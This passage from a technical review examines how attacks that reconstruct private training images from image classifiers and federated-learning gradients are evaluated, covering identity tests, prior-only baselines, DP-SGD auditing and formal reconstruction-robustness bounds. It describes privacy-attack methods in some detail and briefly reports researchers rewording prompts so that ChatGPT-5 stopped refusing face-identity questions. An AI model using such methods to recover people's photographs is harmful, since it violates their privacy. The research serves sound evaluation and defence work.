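| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Portraits from art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | Photographs of faces | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
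| PPA | Dog breeds | Photographs of animals | 82.0% | 74.6% |

For the first attack in the table, the second classifier accepted about 95% of the pictures that Gemini accepted and 90% of those that Gemini rejected. Its result was therefore almost no help in predicting whether Gemini would accept a picture. Judged by Gemini, no attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The standard test can also misjudge defences. Judged by the second classifier, an attack on an undefended 101-layer classifier succeeded 84.7% of the time. The rate appeared to fall to 43.5% with a defence that removes some of the network's connections, and to 34.2% with one that trains the early layers on public images and then keeps them fixed. Judged by Gemini, the attack succeeded 28.7% of the time with no defence, 19.5% with connections removed and 25.1% with the early layers fixed. Removing connections was therefore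 the better defence, and most of the apparent benefit of fixing the early layers came from the second classifier making fewer mistakes.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known kind, a change too small for people to notice makes the classifier change its answer. The opposite is also possible: an attacker can change the input so much that people see something else, while the classifier's answer stays the same. If $f$ is the classifier, $f_o$ an ideal observer, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the altered one, then

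$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_o(x') \neq f_o(x).$$

Ho and colleagues point out that a failed model inversion can satisfy both of these conditions. This follows from the definitions alone, since any face that the attacked classifier accepts and an ideal observer rejects meets them. It doesn't show that the second classifier will make the same mistake.

They base this on the control experiment, in which the second classifier accepted 89% of the failed reconstructions but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the private dataset. A classifier with a very different design accepted 74.0% of the failed reconstructions and 0.2% of the strangers. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data in the same way.

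The control could be harder. It used random strangers, whereas the attack had steered the failed reconstructions towards the target, so some may have had the right sex, age and face shape. The classifier must also choose one of 530 names, so it can choose the right one for a face that resembles the target only slightly more than it resembles anybody else. Gemini, by contrast, could reject the match. Some of the pictures counted as false matches may therefore contain a weak likeness. Photographs of strangers who look like the target would make a better control.

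Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in face recognisers. They ran a simple attack on ArcFace, another widely used recogniser, using a diffusion model and no safeguards against overfitting. ArcFace matched the resulting faces with other photographs of the targets 99.6% of the time. Three recognisers not used in the attack matched them between 61% and 75% of the time. With the safeguards in DiffMI, those three rates rose to between 91% and 96%, so the faces had become better likenesses, not just more likely to be matched by ArcFace.

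### How reliable is the language model?

Ho and colleagues first tested Gemini on real photographs from FaceScrub. It correctly matched 93.8% of the pairs that showed the same person and wrongly matched 4.4% of those that showed different people. On reconstructions, it accepted 95.2% of the pictures that people had judged to show the right person, but also 22.9% of those that people had rejected. Another table in the paper gives 15.1% instead of 22.9%. These percentages fit 18 out of 119 pictures and 35 out of 153, so the two tables probably cover different sets.

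These mistakes matter when few reconstructions are real likenesses. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pictures from the first attack in the table show the right person, and that Gemini makes mistakes at the rates above. Then

$$0.284 = 0.952\,p + 0.229\,(1-p),$$

which gives a $p$ of about 8%. With the lower error rate of 15.1%, $p$ is about 17%. The true success rate could therefore be well below Gemini's 28.4%.

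But the error rate clearly varies between attacks. Gemini accepted only 1.6% of the pictures from the generator trained on art, far fewer than it would have accepted by mistake at either rate. Its instructions didn't mention artistic style, so it may have rejected some of these because they looked like paintings.

The second classifier's rate of false matches was 43.7% when checked against people's judgements, but the rate for attacks on undefended models ranged from 41% to 99% when checked against Gemini's. People's judgements confirm that the standard test is unreliable, but the most extreme figures depend on Gemini's judgement.

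The wording of the question had some effect on the success rate, which averaged 29.2% across three versions, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Changing the reference photographs moved the result by only 0.4 points. Gemini 2.5 gave 29.1%, close to Gemini 2.0's 28.4%. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer about 80% of the questions until the researchers removed the wording about identity, after which it refused fewer than 2%. The private faces belonged to celebrities, whom a general model may already recognize, so it might do worse with people who aren't famous.

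### Does the problem affect gradient inversion?

Ho and colleagues tested only attacks on finished models, so applying their result to gradient inversion is an inference. Model inversion searches for an image that raises the classifier's confidence in one person, while gradient inversion searches for an image whose gradient matches the one from a particular image. An image that looks nothing like the target is much less likely to match a detailed gradient than to get a high confidence score.

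But a gradient also depends on the classifier, and a search can match the gradient more closely without making the picture more accurate. In Fang and colleagues' attack, searching the deepest layers of the generator improved the match with the gradient but made the pictures less like the originals. The risk is probably greatest when noise or compression has removed most of the gradient's detail and left only the label. The attack then has little more information than a model inversion attack.

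The evidence from pixel searches is more reassuring, since Sun and colleagues found that an accurate classifier ranked models much as people did. But when an attack uses a generator, a classifier trained on the same private images could score the attack's mistakes as successes. IIP has the same weakness if the evaluator takes its features from the model under attack. A recogniser trained separately on other people is a safer choice.

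### The case for protecting the person

Even a perfect identity test cannot settle whether a breach means revealing a person or revealing a particular photograph. This distinction predates diffusion attacks. *SecretGen* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contrasted attacks that produce representative pictures of each class with attacks that try to recover every private image.

Wang and colleagues argue that any image people or machines would recognise as the same individual is a privacy breach, even if its details differ from the private photograph. Someone who wants to impersonate a woman, or find her in other photographs, needs a likeness of her face, not a copy of one picture. She can't replace her face as she could a stolen password. An embedding also discards much of what is specific to one photograph, so it would be unreasonable to judge their attack by whether it produces an exact copy.

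Image scores can be misleading for judging identity. In an attack on ArcFace, DiffMI produced images that matched other photographs of the target 94.7% of the time, with an SSIM of 0.33 and an LPIPS of 0.64. An earlier GAN attack had better scores on both, 0.39 and 0.56, but its images matched the person only 59.7% of the time.

The argument matters more for gradients, because all the images on someone's phone may show the same person. Averaging hides the individual photographs but not what they have in common. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* describes an attack, DiffULA, that uses this to search for a single face representing the whole batch. At each step, it makes one copy of the current face for every image in the batch and randomly changes the copies' colour, perspective or sharpness. It then compares their average gradient with the client's. A diffusion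 model keeps the picture looking like a face. The search doesn't get bigger as the client adds images, because the attack still looks for only one picture.

The researchers tested DiffULA on 50 people from CelebA, with 30 photographs each and an untrained ResNet-18. A face detector found a face in every result, compared with 17% of the pictures from GIAS, the attack that adjusts a GAN's weights. But DiffULA's faces were no closer to the right person than those from GIAS. Their average facial similarity to the private photographs was 0.574, against 0.599 for GIAS and 0.711 for the private photographs compared with each other. GIAS had an unfair advantage, since its generator had trained on the private images. But DiffULA also did poorly on a test that didn't involve GIAS. Software that estimates race from a face was right for 29% of DiffULA's results, compared with 89% of the original photographs.

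Another test used batches of 100 photographs, with seven celebrities from a different collection. The average similarity was 0.586, which is hard to interpret without knowing what two strangers would score. The software got the gender right for four of the seven, about what guessing would achieve. The attack can draw a convincing face from a batch of 100, but these results are weak evidence that it draws the right one.

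The method is limited because it fits one picture to the whole batch, and that picture tends towards the average of the batch's images. The more a person's photographs differ in age, pose or lighting, the less the average looks like any of them.

### The case for protecting the photograph

A test of facial identity ignores everything else in the picture, such as a bandaged arm, the inside of someone's home or the person standing next to them. A reconstruction that recovers all of this but blurs the face would pass as harmless. The test may also record a breach when the reconstruction reveals little that is private. A celebrity's face, for example, is already public, and the secret may be that she was at a clinic.

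Li, Bai and colleagues argue in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) that a typical picture of a class reveals what someone looks like if each class is a person, but only what a disease looks like if each class is a disease. Any medical textbook shows the latter, so the private information is in the individual images. They note that even with faces, several different photographs reveal more than one likeness does, including a person's usual hairstyles and accessories.

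Accuracy can't measure this. Suppose a dataset has five photographs of a man, and an attack returns five perfect copies of one of them. A classifier would recognise all five, for an accuracy of 100%, although four of the photographs remain private. Li and colleagues therefore start from the private photographs instead of the reconstructions. They assign each reconstruction to the nearest private photograph and then calculate

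$$\text{DDCS}_{\text{best}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{matched}}\frac{1}{d_i+c}.$$

In the Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS), $N$ is the number of private photographs, $d_i$ is the distance from photograph $i$ to the closest reconstruction assigned to it, and $c$ is a constant that keeps the fraction from growing too large. Photographs with no reconstruction add nothing to the score. With $c = 1$, the five copies of one photograph score 0.2, and perfect copies of all five photographs would score 1. Returning the same picture many times doesn't change DDCS but can make FID worse.

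In their tests on a face classifier with 1,000 people, one attack had an accuracy of 97.7%, but only about 32% of the private photographs had a reconstruction close to them in a network's features. Their own attack raised that share to 39% with the same accuracy. Most of the photographs had no match under DDCS either, and these usually contained more complex features than the matched ones. The accuracy may be too high, because it comes from a second classifier trained on the private faces.

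DDCS assigns every reconstruction to some private photograph, however far away, so a match doesn't show that the attack recovered that photograph. A generic likeness of a man will match whichever of his photographs has the most similar pose. As a result, an attack with only 16.7% accuracy on one classifier scored 0.403, compared with 0.524 for an attack with 97.7% accuracy on another. Random faces from the generator would probably also score well above zero, so a DDCS score is hard to interpret without knowing what they score.

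Tests of whether an attack recovered a particular image also miss leaks that matter to the person pictured. If a reconstruction shows a man clearly but from a new angle, its closest match under IIP may be another photograph of him, which counts as a failure. Similarly, an attack on a batch of 100 photographs of one woman might recover her face without recovering any single photograph.

When a hospital averages the gradients of 100 different patients, a search for one representative face can return a blend that belongs to nobody, and a test of that face would find no breach. But an attack on individual images might still recover a few of them, particularly those with the largest gradients.

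## How much of the picture came from the gradient, and how much from the generator?

Suppose an attack returns a photograph of a smiling woman with brown hair, and the target image also shows a smiling woman with brown hair. The match is weak evidence of a leak if the attacker's generator produces such images most of the time. To measure what the gradient contributed, an evaluator has to score how well the attacker would have done without it. This score is the prior-only baseline, and the leak is the real attack's improvement over it.

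### Three ways to take the gradient away

The simplest baseline is to run the generator without a gradient and compare its pictures with the private images. In the diffusion attack by Meng and colleagues, this only requires setting $m$, the weight of the gradient, to zero. This baseline measures how close a random picture of the right kind, such as a face, comes to the target by chance.

A stricter baseline also gives the generator the label, which the gradient usually reveals, and scores the random dog of the right breed, or the random woman, that it draws. If $S$ is a score on which higher is better, the attack's total gain splits into two parts:

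$$S_{\text{attack}} - S_{\text{random}} = (S_{\text{label}} - S_{\text{random}}) + (S_{\text{attack}} - S_{\text{label}}).$$

The first bracket is the label's contribution, and the second is the contribution of the rest of the gradient. In the test by Yin and colleagues, guessing from the label alone would have found the original 2% of the time and the attack found it 28% of the time, so nearly all of the gain came from the rest of the gradient.

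The third baseline keeps the whole attack and swaps in another person's gradient. Let $R(g_j)$ be the picture that the attack makes from person $j$'s gradient, and $s(R(g_j), x_i)$ its score against person $i$'s photograph. The leak is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[s(R(g_i), x_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\big[s(R(g_j), x_i)\big].$$

Scoring reconstructions against the wrong originals catches effects that the other baselines miss. Besides drawing from a generator, an attack may smooth the picture or pull it towards an average face, and either can raise the score against almost any target. The test takes little extra computation, because an evaluator who has attacked 100 images can score each reconstruction against the 99 other originals, which gives 9,900 mismatched pairs without running the attack again. Using only pairs with the same label also removes the label's contribution.

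No published study of gradient inversion appears to have reported a test with the wrong gradient, but researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain scans have faced the same problem of separating the data's contribution from the generator's. They translate brain activity into the input of a diffusion model, which draws what the person saw or imagined. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) attributes much of the realism in recent results to the diffusion model's own ability to draw plausible pictures and to sorting scans into categories it had trained on. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) describes one cause, "output dimension collapse". If the training pictures fall into a few clusters, the translation step learns to produce only things that resemble them. An attack model trained on a narrow public collection to turn gradients into images could fail in the same way.

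*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of this research, describes a control for human judges. In tests of a system called MIRAGE, people chose between a real reconstruction and one that the system had made from random brain patterns. The generator helped produce both pictures, so only the brain signal could give the real one an advantage. The same design would work for gradients, comparing a reconstruction from the target's gradient with one from a stranger's.

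### Matching the baseline to the attack

A baseline is fair only if it makes the same kind of guess as the attack. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) divides an attacker's error by the error of the best guess that ignores the training run. A ratio of 1 means training revealed nothing useful. For pixel error, the best such guess is the blurry average of all images.

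For LPIPS, the best guess is an average list of features that no actual picture has. Bourne and Allison therefore searched from 16 starting images for the image whose features came closest to that average. The error of the image they found was 4.5% above the theoretical best for CelebA and 13.1% above it for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A fixed picture chosen before the attack can therefore be a hard baseline to beat on LPIPS.

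For attacks that use a generator, the fair comparison is with a random realistic picture, which has twice the squared error of the blur and so scores $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, on Bourne and Allison's scale. A realistic reconstruction that scores 1.1 is therefore evidence of a leak, even though its error is larger than the blur's.

The random-face baseline also needs as many tries as the attack. Some researchers report the best picture in a batch, and Meng and colleagues reported the moment at which their output came closest to the private image. The best of 50 random faces will resemble a target more than a typical random face does, so an evaluator who compares the best attack result with the average random face will mistake chance resemblance for leaked information.

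### Denoising a gradient protected by DP-SGD

The most careful use of such a baseline is by Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*. They assume a server that can alter the model and the loss. The server replaces the network with a single linear layer whose output is the loss, $\ell = Wx$, so the gradient is the image $x$ itself. DP-SGD is then the client's only protection. After clipping to length $C$ and adding noise, the client sends

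$$x_{\text{priv}} = \frac{x}{\lambda} + \xi, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(\frac{\|x\|}{C},\, 1\right), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, C^2\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, which sets the amount of noise relative to $C$. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that simple countermeasures would often stop a server from doing this. But the set-up makes the accounting unusually clean, because the attacker starts with nothing but a dim, noisy copy of the picture and whatever the generator knows.

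The attacker multiplies the noisy picture by $\lambda$ to restore its brightness, which also multiplies the noise. The attacker then finds the diffusion step with slightly more noise than the rescaled picture, adds enough noise to match it, and runs the diffusion model from that step to remove the noise. The model therefore starts from what is left of the private image rather than from pure noise.

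The attacker doesn't know $\lambda$ but can try several values and keep the best-looking result. Schwethelm and colleagues assumed that the attacker finds the exact value. When they tested an attacker who had to estimate the noise level from the picture, the results were only slightly worse.

They report results by the ratio $C/\sigma$, a kind of signal-to-noise ratio where lower values mean more privacy. One of their example images, from CIFAR-10, has a length of 27.24, so the usual clipping limit of 1 makes it about 27 times dimmer. Scaling the picture back up also scales up the noise. At a ratio of 30, the noise in the rescaled picture has a standard deviation of 0.91, nearly the full range from black to white, and at a ratio of 5 it is 5.4.

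Schwethelm and colleagues tested reconstruction on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ (high-quality celebrity faces) and ImageNet, with the last two at 256 by 256 pixels. They scored the results with the image-similarity metrics MSE, LPIPS and SSIM. At ratios of 5 and below, the reconstructions were no closer to their targets than different test images were, on average, to each other. They still looked like photographs because the diffusion model was generating new images. At a ratio of around 20, the details began to differ from the original, but coarse attributes remained, such as the kind of object, the main colours or a person's gender.

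The generator, a diffusion model, did help the attacker. An attacker who simply kept the noisy picture got worse results. Two conventional denoising programs, which use general patterns in images but haven't learned from a particular collection, did much worse than the generator at every privacy level. An attacker who had a list of 256 candidates that included the target did better than the generator and usually recovered the exact image.

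Random test images are a suitable comparison for this attack because its results are also realistic pictures. If the diffusion model sampled perfectly from the images that fit the noisy picture, any remaining information would make its results closer to the target, on average, than random photographs are. Results that are no closer than random test images therefore mean that this attack got almost nothing from the gradient. The gradient may still have contained enough information to pick the target from a short list of candidates, which takes much less.

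The baseline also doesn't account for the label. The attributes that remained at a ratio of 20 are often those a classifier predicts, and a client whose model predicts gender might reveal the gender anyway. A comparison with random test images of the same class would have shown how much the noisy picture revealed beyond the label.

### When the generator learned from other kinds of image

Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the test with generators trained on different datasets from the ones being reconstructed. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. Another, trained on ImageNet, reconstructed celebrity faces and then grey chest X-rays from CheXpert.

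Reconstructions got worse as the private images differed more from the generator's training images, and less noise was enough to push them below the baseline. Even mismatched generators gave reasonable reconstructions with little noise, but with heavy noise the results resembled the generator's training images more than the private ones. The mismatched generator used by Jeon and colleagues had failed completely, probably because their search could return only images the generator could produce, whereas the diffusion model here started from the private image itself.

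The gradient contained the same information whichever generator the attacker used, so the drop in quality reflects the attacker's knowledge. Part of the drop also depends on the baseline. A random ImageNet picture resembles a chest X-ray much less than another chest X-ray does, so the ImageNet model starts far below the average similarity between X-rays. The gradient could improve its reconstructions a lot without bringing them up to that average. Random pictures from the ImageNet model would be a fairer baseline.

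### Agreement between repeated samples

Unlike an evaluator, an attacker can't compare a reconstruction with the original. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that the attacker run the random version of the diffusion process several times on the same noisy picture and see which features stay the same. They made five pictures from each of the 5,000 noisy images. On all three datasets, the average similarity of the five pictures to each other was close to their true similarity to the original. In one example, hair colour stayed the same down to a ratio of 20 and gender down to 5.

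This works because, if the generator samples correctly, the private image is another draw from the images that fit the gradient. On average, two samples therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from the original. The method fails if the generator's distribution doesn't match the one the private images come from. A generator that almost never produces facial scars will leave out a woman's scar in all five pictures, and the attacker will wrongly conclude that she doesn't have one.

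Agreement can also come entirely from the generator. If 80% of its faces smile, five pictures made without any gradient will all be smiling about a third of the time. If only 5% of its faces wear glasses, all five will wear them about one time in three million. Five smiling faces are weak evidence that the gradient revealed a smile, while five faces with glasses are very strong evidence that it revealed glasses. The attacker may well be right that the target is smiling, but could have guessed that without the gradient. Running the generator without the gradient shows how common each feature is.

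Agreement between runs also counts for less if the attack forces it. Yin and colleagues ran their search from several random starting points and pulled the results towards a shared consensus image. This gave their best-looking pictures, but it means the similarity between the runs comes partly from the attack.

### How much can a good starting point add?

A reconstruction can be shaped by a prior even when the attack uses no generator. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022), the attack on medical images starts its search from an existing chest X-ray, partly to speed up the search. The result may look like a chest X-ray only because the search started from one.

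Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much a good start can help. They assumed an honest-but-curious server that knows the label and sees the gradient of a single image. They gave the attacker a hint that no real attacker would have, a mixture of the private image $x^*$ and random noise $x_0$:

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*.$$

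The attack then searched from that starting image until it converged. If the gradient determines the image, the search should end near the target even when it starts from pure noise ($\alpha = 0$). If the gradient contains too little information, the result will only be about as good as the starting image.

A failed attack is hard to interpret, because the gradient may lack the information or the search may have missed it. The researchers therefore built a probe that moves from noise to the target in small steps. At each step, it checks whether moving towards the target improves the match between gradients more than any of ten random moves of the same length. The non-specificity rate, $\nu$, is the share of cases in which a random move did better, averaged over the path up to $\alpha = 0.9$. A rate near 0 means the gradient match guides the search towards the target, and a rate near 1 means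 it gives no useful direction. The probe takes about a tenth of the computation of one attack, but only an evaluator who has the private image can run it.

The table shows results for five modern image classifiers. Swin-T, its successor SwinV2-T and ViT-B/16 are transformers, ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, and MaxViT-T combines the two designs. For the CIFAR-10 tests, the researchers adapted the first layers to 32×32-pixel images. For the ImageNet tests, they used the standard versions at 224×224 pixels and started the reconstructions from noise.

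| Model | CIFAR-10: result of the attack | CIFAR-10: $\nu$ | ImageNet: SSIM | ImageNet: what the picture showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Accurate from any start | 0.00 | 0.387 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| SwinV2-T | Accurate from any start | 0.05 | 0.338 | Traces of colour |
| ConvNeXt-T | Only as good as the start | 0.01 | 0.343 | Traces of colour |
| ViT-B/16 | Only as good as the start | 0.09 | 0.017 | Noise |
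| MaxViT-T | Only as good as the start | 0.76 | 0.214 | Noise |

On CIFAR-10, MaxViT-T's LPIPS distance rose from 0.014 to 0.131 as the attack's starting image became less informative. Attacks on the resistant models still produced pictures better than their noisy starting points, but Valadi and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the total-variation penalty, which removes noise from any picture. Repeating the attack with a gradient from an unrelated image would show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

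The probe helps explain the failures. With MaxViT-T, a random move gave a better match than a move towards the target along most of the path, so a search starting from noise had little to guide it. With ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the match improved towards the target, but the attack still failed. Valadi and colleagues think many different images fit those gradients about equally well. At ImageNet's resolution the probe didn't help, because it gave a $\nu$ of 0 for every model, including those that resisted the attack.

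Even at a batch size of one, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure from an ImageNet photograph. With two images in the batch, its reconstruction was noise (SSIM 0.108). Three object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, also resisted reconstruction at a batch size of one when clients trained them in the usual way. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, leaked faint shapes when the client fixed its normalisation statistics, which is unusual in training.

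Each of these results comes from a single target image. The researchers chose images that seemed easy to attack, which makes the failures more convincing. But they picked the ImageNet target using Swin-T, so it may have suited that model better than the others. They also say that small networks on low-resolution medical images resemble the set-ups that leaked.

Valadi and colleagues call their noisy hint an upper bound on what a prior can contribute. The hint gives the search a very generous starting point, but a generator rules out unnatural pictures throughout the search. If thousands of images fit the gradient and only a few look like photographs, a generator could find one of those few, while a search that began near the target might drift away. The experiment therefore limits only what a better start can add. Valadi and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover learned priors, and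 they cite GradViT, an attack on vision transformers that recovered images of 224 by 224 pixels using the statistics of a pretrained network as a prior.

### Many training sets fit the same finished model

A similar question arises when the attacker has a finished model and no gradients. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) introduced an attack that relies on a known property of some classifiers with two classes. After long training, the parameters $\theta$ approach a weighted sum of gradients at the training images, up to an overall scale:

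$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\nabla_\theta\big[y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i)\big], \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the class of image $x_i$ (1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ is that image's weight in the sum. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for images and weights that satisfy the equation. The parameters serve the same purpose as the averaged gradient in gradient inversion.

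Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the true training images are rarely the only solution. In a network with two layers of weights, two images, $x + \alpha\nu$ and $x - \beta\nu$, can replace one image $x$, where $\nu$ is a change to the pixels. With the right coefficients, the two changes cancel in the sum. The equation still holds as long as both new images have the same class as $x$ and activate the same units. If the training images never vary in some direction, the false images can lie any distance away in that direction.

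If a corner pixel is black in every photograph of a handwritten digit, the trained network is insensitive to that pixel, so one false image could have a brightness of 1,000 there and another −1,000. Anyone who knows that brightness runs from 0 to 1 can dismiss both. The title refers to this sort of prior. Knowing the range in which the data lie is a much weaker prior than an image generator.

Refael and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere in 784 dimensions, then ran the attack from starting points at different distances from the centre. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, with final mismatches between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from the sphere's radius. They also shifted the brightness of every CIFAR training image by an amount unknown to the attacker.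 The attack still recovered vague traces of a few images with a shift of 0.5, but failed entirely with a shift of 5.

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, had found the same dependence by starting the search from real photographs. They trained small classifiers on one part of CIFAR-10 and started the attack from pictures in another part. The attack returned those pictures, although the classifiers had not been trained on them. On a network with one hidden layer, a search started from random noise returned noise that matched the parameters about 28 times more closely than the result of a search started from the true training images. A close match with the parameters was therefore no evidence of a good reconstruction.

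Runkel and colleagues conclude that some privacy survives because the attacker can't tell which realistic pictures are training images. In one set of five reconstructions from an earlier attack, four closely resembled training images and the fifth did not, but it looked just as plausible. According to *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022), training with differential privacy limits the probability that a plausible record was in the training set, even when a reconstruction closely matches it.

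"No prior, no leakage" does not hold as a general rule, because an attacker can recover a single image exactly from its gradient at a fully connected first layer, without any prior. Refael and colleagues' theorem covers only trained networks and an attacker who uses nothing but the equation above. Their suggested defence, a secret shift of the training data, may be fragile, since they acknowledge that an attacker might infer the data's range from the model.

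### A prior is public knowledge

A reconstruction that needs both the gradient and a prior is still a leak. Anyone can download a face generator or look up the range of a pixel, so an attacker who receives a client's gradient can use these priors too.

*Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) offers a way to measure the gradient's contribution. The attacker starts with a set of equally likely images and gets one guess. The leak is the attacker's chance of success after seeing the gradient divided by the chance before. Suppose a generator has narrowed the possibilities to 1,024 faces and the gradient supplies the 10 bits needed to choose between them. Seeing the gradient raises the attacker's chance from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, so the leak is a factor of 1,024. The attacker still needs the generator, because 10 bits alone are far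 too few to describe a face.

The reply is therefore compatible with the prior-only baseline, which subtracts only what the prior achieves alone, here almost nothing, and keeps everything that the prior and the gradient achieve together. But the reply is a reason not to treat an attack's failure without a generator as evidence of safety, and so not to read too much into Valadi and colleagues' results.

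The size of the leak therefore also depends on the attacker. If the server already knows that an update came from one of two patients, and has both their photographs, the gradient can at most double its chance of being right. An attacker can also know too little to use what the gradient reveals. Bourne and Allison attacked the linear model that Schwethelm and colleagues used. Their attacker had 44,000 other CelebA faces and returned their average, weighted by how well each face explained the noisy gradient. In a test where the gradients could reveal up to 72 bits about each target, the pixel error was still 71–73% of that of the best blind guess. Singling out one of 44,000 faces takes fewer than 16 bits, but none of those faces was a near copy of the target, so the extra information was of little use.

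Subtracting a generator's baseline isolates the gradient's contribution only if the generator's prior is public. If a generator was trained on clients' gradients, like one that Jeon and colleagues built, its random pictures already contain private information, so subtracting its baseline would hide part of the leak. The same would happen with a generator trained on the photographs under test. An evaluator therefore needs a generator that was never trained on data from the people whose pictures are being reconstructed.

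Not every detail in a reconstructed picture is a leak. Suppose the gradient determines a man's hair colour and the shape of his face, and the generator fills in his eyes at random. His hair colour and face shape have leaked, even though the attacker needed a generator to see them, but his eyes haven't, because another run would have drawn different ones.

Some details come from both the gradient and the generator. If the gradient shows that a man is elderly, the generator may give him grey hair because most elderly men in its training pictures have it. Grey hair will then be right more often than it would be with a stranger's gradient, so it counts as leaked under that comparison. That seems correct, since the attacker has gained a reason to believe this man has grey hair. But some elderly men have dark hair, and for them the same inference produces an equally convincing picture with the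 wrong hair colour.

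## Can a successful reconstruction be defined formally?

Subtracting a baseline shows how much one attack gained from a gradient, but a better attack might have gained more. A developer who wants to promise a client that nobody can reconstruct her photograph needs a definition of success that covers every possible attack. Researchers have proposed several such definitions since 2022, most of which fix a fault in an earlier one.

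### Reconstruction robustness

Much of this work builds on a definition from Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. They assume an "informed" attacker who knows the training program and every training record except one, and who sees whatever the program releases. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that stops the informed attacker also stops weaker ones. In their experiments the program released a finished model, but the definition also applies to a program that releases gradients.

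Using the definition requires choosing an error function, a threshold and a prior. The error function $\ell(z,\hat z)$ measures how far a reconstruction $\hat z$ is from the private record $z$, for example by pixel error, LPIPS or the distance between two face embeddings. The threshold $\eta$ is the largest error that still counts as a success. The prior $\pi$ is a probability distribution that describes the attacker's beliefs about the private record before seeing the release.

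A training program $M$ is then $(\eta,\gamma)$-reconstruction robust if, for every attack $A$ and every set of other records $D_-$,

$$\Pr_{Z\sim\pi,\;\; y\sim M(D_-\cup\{Z\})}\big[\ell(Z, A(y))\le\eta\big]\le\gamma.$$

A private record $Z$ is drawn from the prior, training uses it together with the other records, and the attacker receives the release $y$. The definition requires that no attacker get within $\eta$ of $Z$ with probability greater than $\gamma$.

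That share means little without a comparison, because some priors make guessing easy. Balle and colleagues therefore define a baseline,

$$\kappa=\sup_{z_0}\;\Pr_{Z\sim\pi}\big[\ell(Z,z_0)\le\eta\big],$$

which is the success rate of an attacker who ignores the release and always submits the same, best-chosen picture $z_0$. If the program satisfies $\varepsilon$-DP (with $\delta = 0$), then every attack succeeds with probability at most

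$$\gamma=\kappa\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If a fixed record replaces the private record before training, the release contains no information about $Z$, so no attack can succeed more often than $\kappa$. DP guarantees that no outcome, including a successful reconstruction, is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the private record as with its replacement.

Suppose that guessing the same picture for everyone, even the best such picture, would count as a successful reconstruction for only one person in a million. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no attack can succeed more than about 2.7 times in a million, and with $\varepsilon = 8$, no more than 0.3% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 14$, the upper limit on the success probability is above 1, so it gives no protection.

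An $\varepsilon$ of 8 gives almost no protection against membership inference, in which the attacker only has to decide whether a known record was in the training data. If both answers are initially equally likely, the guarantee allows the attacker to be right 99.97% of the time. Balle and colleagues argue that developers who care only about reconstruction can add less noise and keep more accuracy. They also proved that, conversely, a program must satisfy DP if it is robust enough against exact reconstruction, even by attackers who have narrowed the private record down to two possibilities.

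The limit depends strongly on the prior. Suppose the attacker knows only that a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and success means getting within half the radius. Then $\kappa$ is $2^{-3072}$, and the limit does not become useless until $\varepsilon$ is above 2,100. An attacker with a face generator knows much more. If one well-chosen face would count as a successful reconstruction for one person in a thousand, the limit becomes useless once $\varepsilon$ passes 6.9.

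In practice, DP-SGD has a small $\delta$ above zero, so the simple formula doesn't apply to it directly. Balle and colleagues proved a similar limit for Rényi DP, a version of the guarantee that suits Gaussian noise. When they trained classifiers of handwritten digits with DP, even a large $\varepsilon$ defeated their attack while barely reducing the classifiers' accuracy. At strong privacy levels, the attack produced what they call "realistic but wildly incorrect reconstructions". These count as failures under their definition because the error function compares each picture with its target, regardless of how natural it looks.

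### Picking the target from a list

With real photographs, $\kappa$ is hard to determine, and the Rényi limit is loose. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, avoid the first problem by giving the attacker $n$ equally likely candidates, one of which is the target. The attacker succeeds only by naming the right one, so $\kappa$ is exactly $1/n$. The attacker also sees every noisy gradient from training.

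Realism plays no role in this version, because the attacker always answers with a record from the list. It can also isolate the part of the picture that matters. In their example, an attacker looking at a photograph of a car wants only the four digits on its number plate, so the list has 10,000 entries.

Their limit comes from comparing two distributions of noisy gradients, one with the target's contribution and one without it. When every training step uses every record, it reduces to a simple formula. After $k$ steps with noise multiplier $\sigma$, the attacker's success rate is at most

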